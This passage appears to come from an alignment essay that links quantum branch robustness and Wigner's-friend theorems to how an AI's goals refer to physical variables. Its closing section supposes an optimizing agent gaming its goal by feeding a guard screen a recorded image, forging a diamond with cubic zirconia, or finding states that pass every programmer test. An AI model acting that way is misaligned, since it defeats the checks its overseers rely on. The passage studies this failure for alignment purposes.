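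Let $|x\rangle$ be the live cat and $|y\rangle$ the dead one, and let $|\psi\rangle=(|x\rangle+|y\rangle)/\sqrt2$ and $|\phi\rangle=(|x\rangle-|y\rangle)/\sqrt2$. Suppose a circuit $A$ tells these two superpositions apart by setting one qubit to 0 for $|\psi\rangle$ and 1 for $|\phi\rangle$. The dead cat can then be written as $(|\psi\rangle-|\phi\rangle)/\sqrt2$, and three steps revive it:

1. Apply $A$, which labels the $|\psi\rangle$ part with 0 and the $|\phi\rangle$ part with 1.
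2. Apply one gate that reverses the sign of the part labeled 1.
3. Run $A$ backward. The result is $(|\psi\rangle+|\phi\rangle)/\sqrt2$, which is the live cat.

The same steps kill a live cat, so the procedure swaps the two states. Conversely, an experimenter with a circuit that swaps them can distinguish $|\psi\rangle$ from $|\phi\rangle$. The experimenter prepares an extra qubit in $|+\rangle$ and applies the swap only if that qubit is 1. The swap leaves $|\psi\rangle$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $|\phi\rangle$, so the extra qubit ends in $|+\rangle$ for $|\psi\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ for $|\phi\rangle$.

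Even a partial ability to swap $|x\rangle$ and $|y\rangle$ gives some ability to distinguish $|\psi\rangle$ from $|\phi\rangle$. If a circuit turns $|x\rangle$ into $|y\rangle$ with amplitude $a$ and $|y\rangle$ into $|x\rangle$ with amplitude $b$, it allows a test whose chance of success differs between $|\psi\rangle$ and $|\phi\rangle$ by $|a+b|/2$. The test is useless if $a=1$ and $b=-1$, and for some pairs of states, removing the minus sign takes an exponentially larger circuit. This exception doesn't apply to a cat, because a live cat is easy to tell from a dead one, so the experimenter could correct the sign after the swap.

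Killing a cat is easy, but it doesn't reveal interference. It would if it gave $a=1$ and $b=0$, a difference of one half. But $|x\rangle$ and $|y\rangle$ specify the exact state of every atom, and poison leaves the cat in one of a vast number of dead states, almost never the one in the superposition. For the same reason, stealing the diamond is easier than swapping its branches.

### Branches that can withstand an adversary

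Taylor and McCulloch call branches good if swapping them takes many more operations than telling them apart. This is enough in nature, where stray errors ruin the phase long before anything could measure it. An agent could keep correcting the errors, however. They compare such an agent to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so reverses the growth of entropy. Their "adversarially robust" branches are meant to withstand even an imperfect demon. They satisfy

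$$\mathcal C_I>e^{\lambda\,\mathcal C_D},$$

where $\lambda$ is proportional to $\ln(1/p)$ and $p$ is the lowest error rate anyone can achieve per round of correction.

The exponential comes from the surface code, which stores one qubit in a grid of physical qubits. Let the grid be $L$ qubits long and $l$ wide. Swapping the two codewords takes a chain of $L$ gates along the grid, while a chain of $l$ errors across it reverses their relative phase. Anyone measuring the phase has to finish the long chain before errors complete a short one. Correction fails only if errors hit at least half the qubits on a line across the grid, so the rate of phase errors is roughly

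$$P\approx L\,\frac{l!}{\lceil l/2\rceil!\,\lfloor l/2\rfloor!}\,p^{\lceil l/2\rceil}.$$

With $p=0.001$, phase errors become practically certain in a grid one qubit wide once its length reaches about 1,000. The length must reach about 330,000 for a width of 3, and about 100 million for a width of 5. The length needed for the correction to fail therefore grows exponentially with the width. Taylor and McCulloch conjecture that the same pattern holds for branches in general.

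If this formula carried over to a one-carat diamond, with $L=10^{22}$, its branches would be robust as long as telling "in" from "out" took no more than about sixteen operations. At an error rate of one in a million, the limit would be about six. Checking a few places in the box for carbon might take few enough operations to stay within even the lower limit. This is only a rough extrapolation, but it suggests the diamond is safe from such an agent.

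Robustness may not last, though. Scrambling makes both complexities grow, eventually at the same rate. Suppose they start at 1 and 1,000 and later reach about 1,000 and 2,000. The gap is as large as before, so the branches are still good, but 2,000 is far less than exponential in 1,000. The information that distinguishes the branches is now almost as hard to access as their phase, so a few errors no longer destroy the phase, and a demon might be able to measure it. Conserved quantities could prevent this by keeping the branches easy to tell apart. An example is the number of carbon nuclei in the box, which is conserved as long as no carbon crosses the walls.

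### Wigner's friend

Goals about observers are less secure. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in an isolated laboratory who checks whether an atom is on the left or the right. The friend sees one or the other, but Wigner, outside, describes the laboratory by

$$\frac{|L\rangle|\text{saw }L\rangle+|R\rangle|\text{saw }R\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

If Wigner could control every particle in the laboratory, he could test for this state and would always find it. If the friend's observation had left only one of the two alternatives, the test would succeed half the time. Wigner found it absurd that the friend could be in "suspended animation" until someone asked, and concluded that quantum mechanics must work differently for conscious beings.

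Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations*, turned the puzzle into a theorem. In its simplest version, Alice plays Wigner, Charlie is the friend, and Bob is far away. Charlie and Bob each receive one of two entangled particles, and Charlie measures his, with a result $c$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Alice then either asks Charlie what he saw and adopts his answer ($A_1=c$), or reverses everything that happened in his laboratory and measures the particle herself ($A_2$). Reversal erases Charlie's memory. Bob chooses between two measurements, $B_1$ and $B_2$. The theorem combines three assumptions under the name "local friendliness":

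- Absoluteness of observed events: whatever someone observes is a single fact, not a fact relative to a person or a branch.
- Locality: a choice of measurement does not affect distant results.
- No-superdeterminism: experimenters can choose measurements independently of what has already happened.

Together they imply

$$-\langle A_1B_1\rangle+\langle A_1B_2\rangle-\langle A_2B_1\rangle-\langle A_2B_2\rangle\le2.$$

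To see why, take only the runs in which Charlie saw $+1$. By absoluteness, this is a definite set of runs, even though Alice erases the result in some of them. Let $\alpha$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the averages of $A_2$, $B_1$ and $B_2$ in these runs, which locality makes independent of the other person's choice. Since $A_1$ is always 1, the first two terms add up to $b_2-b_1$. The product of two numbers that are each $\pm1$ equals $|A+B|-1$, so $\langle A_2B_i\rangle$ is at least $|\alpha+b_i|-1$. The whole expression is therefore at most

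$$2+(b_2-b_1)-|\alpha+b_1|-|\alpha+b_2|.$$

This can't exceed 2, because $b_2-b_1$ is the difference between $\alpha+b_2$ and $\alpha+b_1$. The same limit applies to the runs with $-1$. By no-superdeterminism, the share of each kind of run doesn't depend on the measurements chosen, so the limit also holds on average.

Quantum theory predicts values up to $2\sqrt2$ (about 2.83). If someone can reverse an observer and quantum theory still holds, at least one assumption is false. Many-worlds and relational interpretations give up absoluteness, and Bohm's theory gives up locality. Collapse theories can keep all three assumptions because they imply that nobody could reverse a large enough observer. Rejecting probability theory doesn't resolve the conflict. *A possibilistic no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (Haddara and Cavalcanti, 2022) proves a version of the theorem that refers only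 to which events are possible.

### An AI as the friend

Bong and colleagues also tested their inequalities, but each friend was the path of a photon, which few people would call an observer. Reversing a human being is impossible in practice. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, therefore propose using QUALL-E as the friend, a human-level AI running on a quantum computer, whose operations are reversible by design.

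Their theorem replaces absoluteness with three assumptions about thoughts, which *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) summarizes. Physical supervenience means that every thought depends on a physical process in a bounded region of space and time. Ego absolutism means that "my communicable thoughts are absolutely real." Friendliness extends this to anyone whose cognitive ability is at least equal to mine. According to the theorem, these three assumptions and local agency (which combines locality and no-superdeterminism) cannot all be true if human-level AI and large, fast quantum computers are both possible.

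Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, objects that the proof must also rule out the number of thinkers changing during the experiment, which he argues could happen naturally even in a single world. He also doubts that human-level ability is enough to justify the assumptions, and suggests that the assumptions require consciousness. Aaronson, in *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, leaves open what, if anything, an observer in a superposition would be conscious of, since such an observer would be radically unlike any system we have experience with.

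### A goal about what the friend saw

None of these physicists discusses goals, but their work has fairly clear consequences for a goal such as "the friend saw the atom on the left." A projection operator gives that statement a weight of one half at the moment the friend looks, and this weight is well defined even if Alice later erases the memory.

A goal that combines the observation with a later event is harder to interpret. Suppose the agent wants the friend to see "left" and Wigner's test then to succeed. This sequence fails the consistency condition for histories, just as "left, then pass" did for an undisturbed atom, so the usual formula doesn't give it a probability. Bohm's theory assigns the sequence a probability because the particles follow definite paths, but in many-worlds theory there is no single fact about which result the friend saw. Two agents using these theories could therefore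 agree on every experimental prediction and still disagree about what their shared goal requires. A goal stated in Kosoy's formal computational realism would avoid this disagreement because it would be defined by which programs the universe runs.

The programmers could also count only observations that leave redundant records outside the laboratory. If a single photon escapes with a clear record of what the friend saw, Alice can't restore the original state without retrieving that photon. This rule would exclude QUALL-E's erased observations but keep nearly everything people see.

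### How close are experiments?

In the newest test, Laux and Cavalcanti (2026, *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*) ran four simple agents in the role of the friend on an IBM quantum computer. The simplest switches a qubit on or off depending on what it measured. The most elaborate measures a qubit, stores the result and uses it to decide how much to stake on the next measurement. When Alice reverses this agent, she also undoes its bet, so the researchers scored the bets only in the runs where she asked for its result.

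All four agents exceeded the limit of 2. The simplest reached 2.47 and the betting agent 2.31, compared with an ideal of 2.83. We would expect this decline from noise in longer circuits, but the data can't rule out that the agent's complexity also contributes. The test also had loopholes. Alice and Bob shared one chip, but ruling out signals between them during the longest circuit would require placing them about 1.8 kilometers apart. For a human-level AI, *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024) gives a separation of at least the distance from the earth to the moon.

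According to Laux and Cavalcanti, AI has advanced remarkably since Wiseman and colleagues made their proposal, but quantum computers lag far behind. In 2024, Google researchers used 101 physical qubits to store one error-corrected qubit, and an error occurred in about 0.14 percent of correction cycles.

Interference experiments with solid matter are also far from the scale of a diamond. In 2025 physicists at the University of Vienna reported interference of sodium clusters with more than 7,000 atoms each, but a one-carat diamond has about $10^{18}$ times as many. The measuring device may be a further obstacle. In *Macroscopic superpositions require tremendous measurement devices*, Skotiniotis, Dür and Sekatski (2017) argue that the device's size must grow as the square of the size of the superposition, so a cat would need a device as big as the earth. By the same rule, a one-carat diamond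 would need a device of roughly $10^{44}$ atoms, the mass of a large asteroid. Using superpositions of the parts of a system relative to each other avoids this limit.

### Cheaper ways to spoil a goal

An agent could make its goal meaningless even without a quantum computer. Emergent variables summarize the states that normally occur, and an agent that optimizes strongly may bring about unusual ones. The examples below are inferences from the physicists' criteria.

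Suppose an agent has de Blanc's goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and its programmers define temperature as the average energy of the molecules' motion. This definition is accurate in an ordinary room. But a jet of nitrogen close to absolute zero, moving at about 510 meters per second, has the same average energy as still nitrogen at room temperature. If producing the jet were easier than heating the room, the agent would choose the jet.

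The diamond has a similar weakness. One candidate for $P_{\text{in}}$ counts the carbon nuclei in the box and the pairs of nuclei close enough to be bonded. Grinding the stone into grains a micrometer across breaks far less than 1 percent of its bonds, so by this test there is still a diamond in the box. An agent guarding against theft might even prefer the grains, since few thieves would want them. But the stone's position was a natural latent only because it could be inferred from any layer of the stone. Once the agent scatters the grains, that variable no longer exists. Defining the diamond by its bonds and defining it by the natural latent give the same answer for every diamond in a jeweler's shop, but different answers for the scattered grains.

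The past rarity of such cases makes little difference, as with translations that rely on natural latents. Suppose a screen has wrongly shown a diamond on only one night in 10,000, and an agent maximizes the chance that the screen shows one. If guarding the stone keeps a diamond on the screen 99 percent of the time, and feeding the screen a recorded image does so 99.99 percent of the time, the agent will choose the recording every night.

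Redundancy protects facts about the past from erasure better than it protects facts about the present from imitation. Forging the light from a diamond one photon at a time would be hopeless, but a forger only has to put a piece of cubic zirconia in the box. The light from it will then carry many independent, easily read records that all support the false conclusion that the box holds a diamond. Erasing genuine records is much harder, because light that has escaped into space is beyond anyone's reach.

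Whether the agent has a reason to forge records depends on which variable its goal refers to. If the goal is $P_{\text{in}}$, the agent's model predicts an empty box behind the forged image, so forging the image doesn't achieve the goal. If the translation into the new model selected "the records show a diamond" instead, forgery does achieve it. The programmers could reduce the harm from this mistake by requiring several definitions to hold at once, such as the right number of bonds, the right thermal conductivity and a single rigid piece. Grit would fail the single-piece test, and cubic zirconia would fail the bond test. But the agent can search for a state that passes every test, and it may find one the programmers didn't anticipate.
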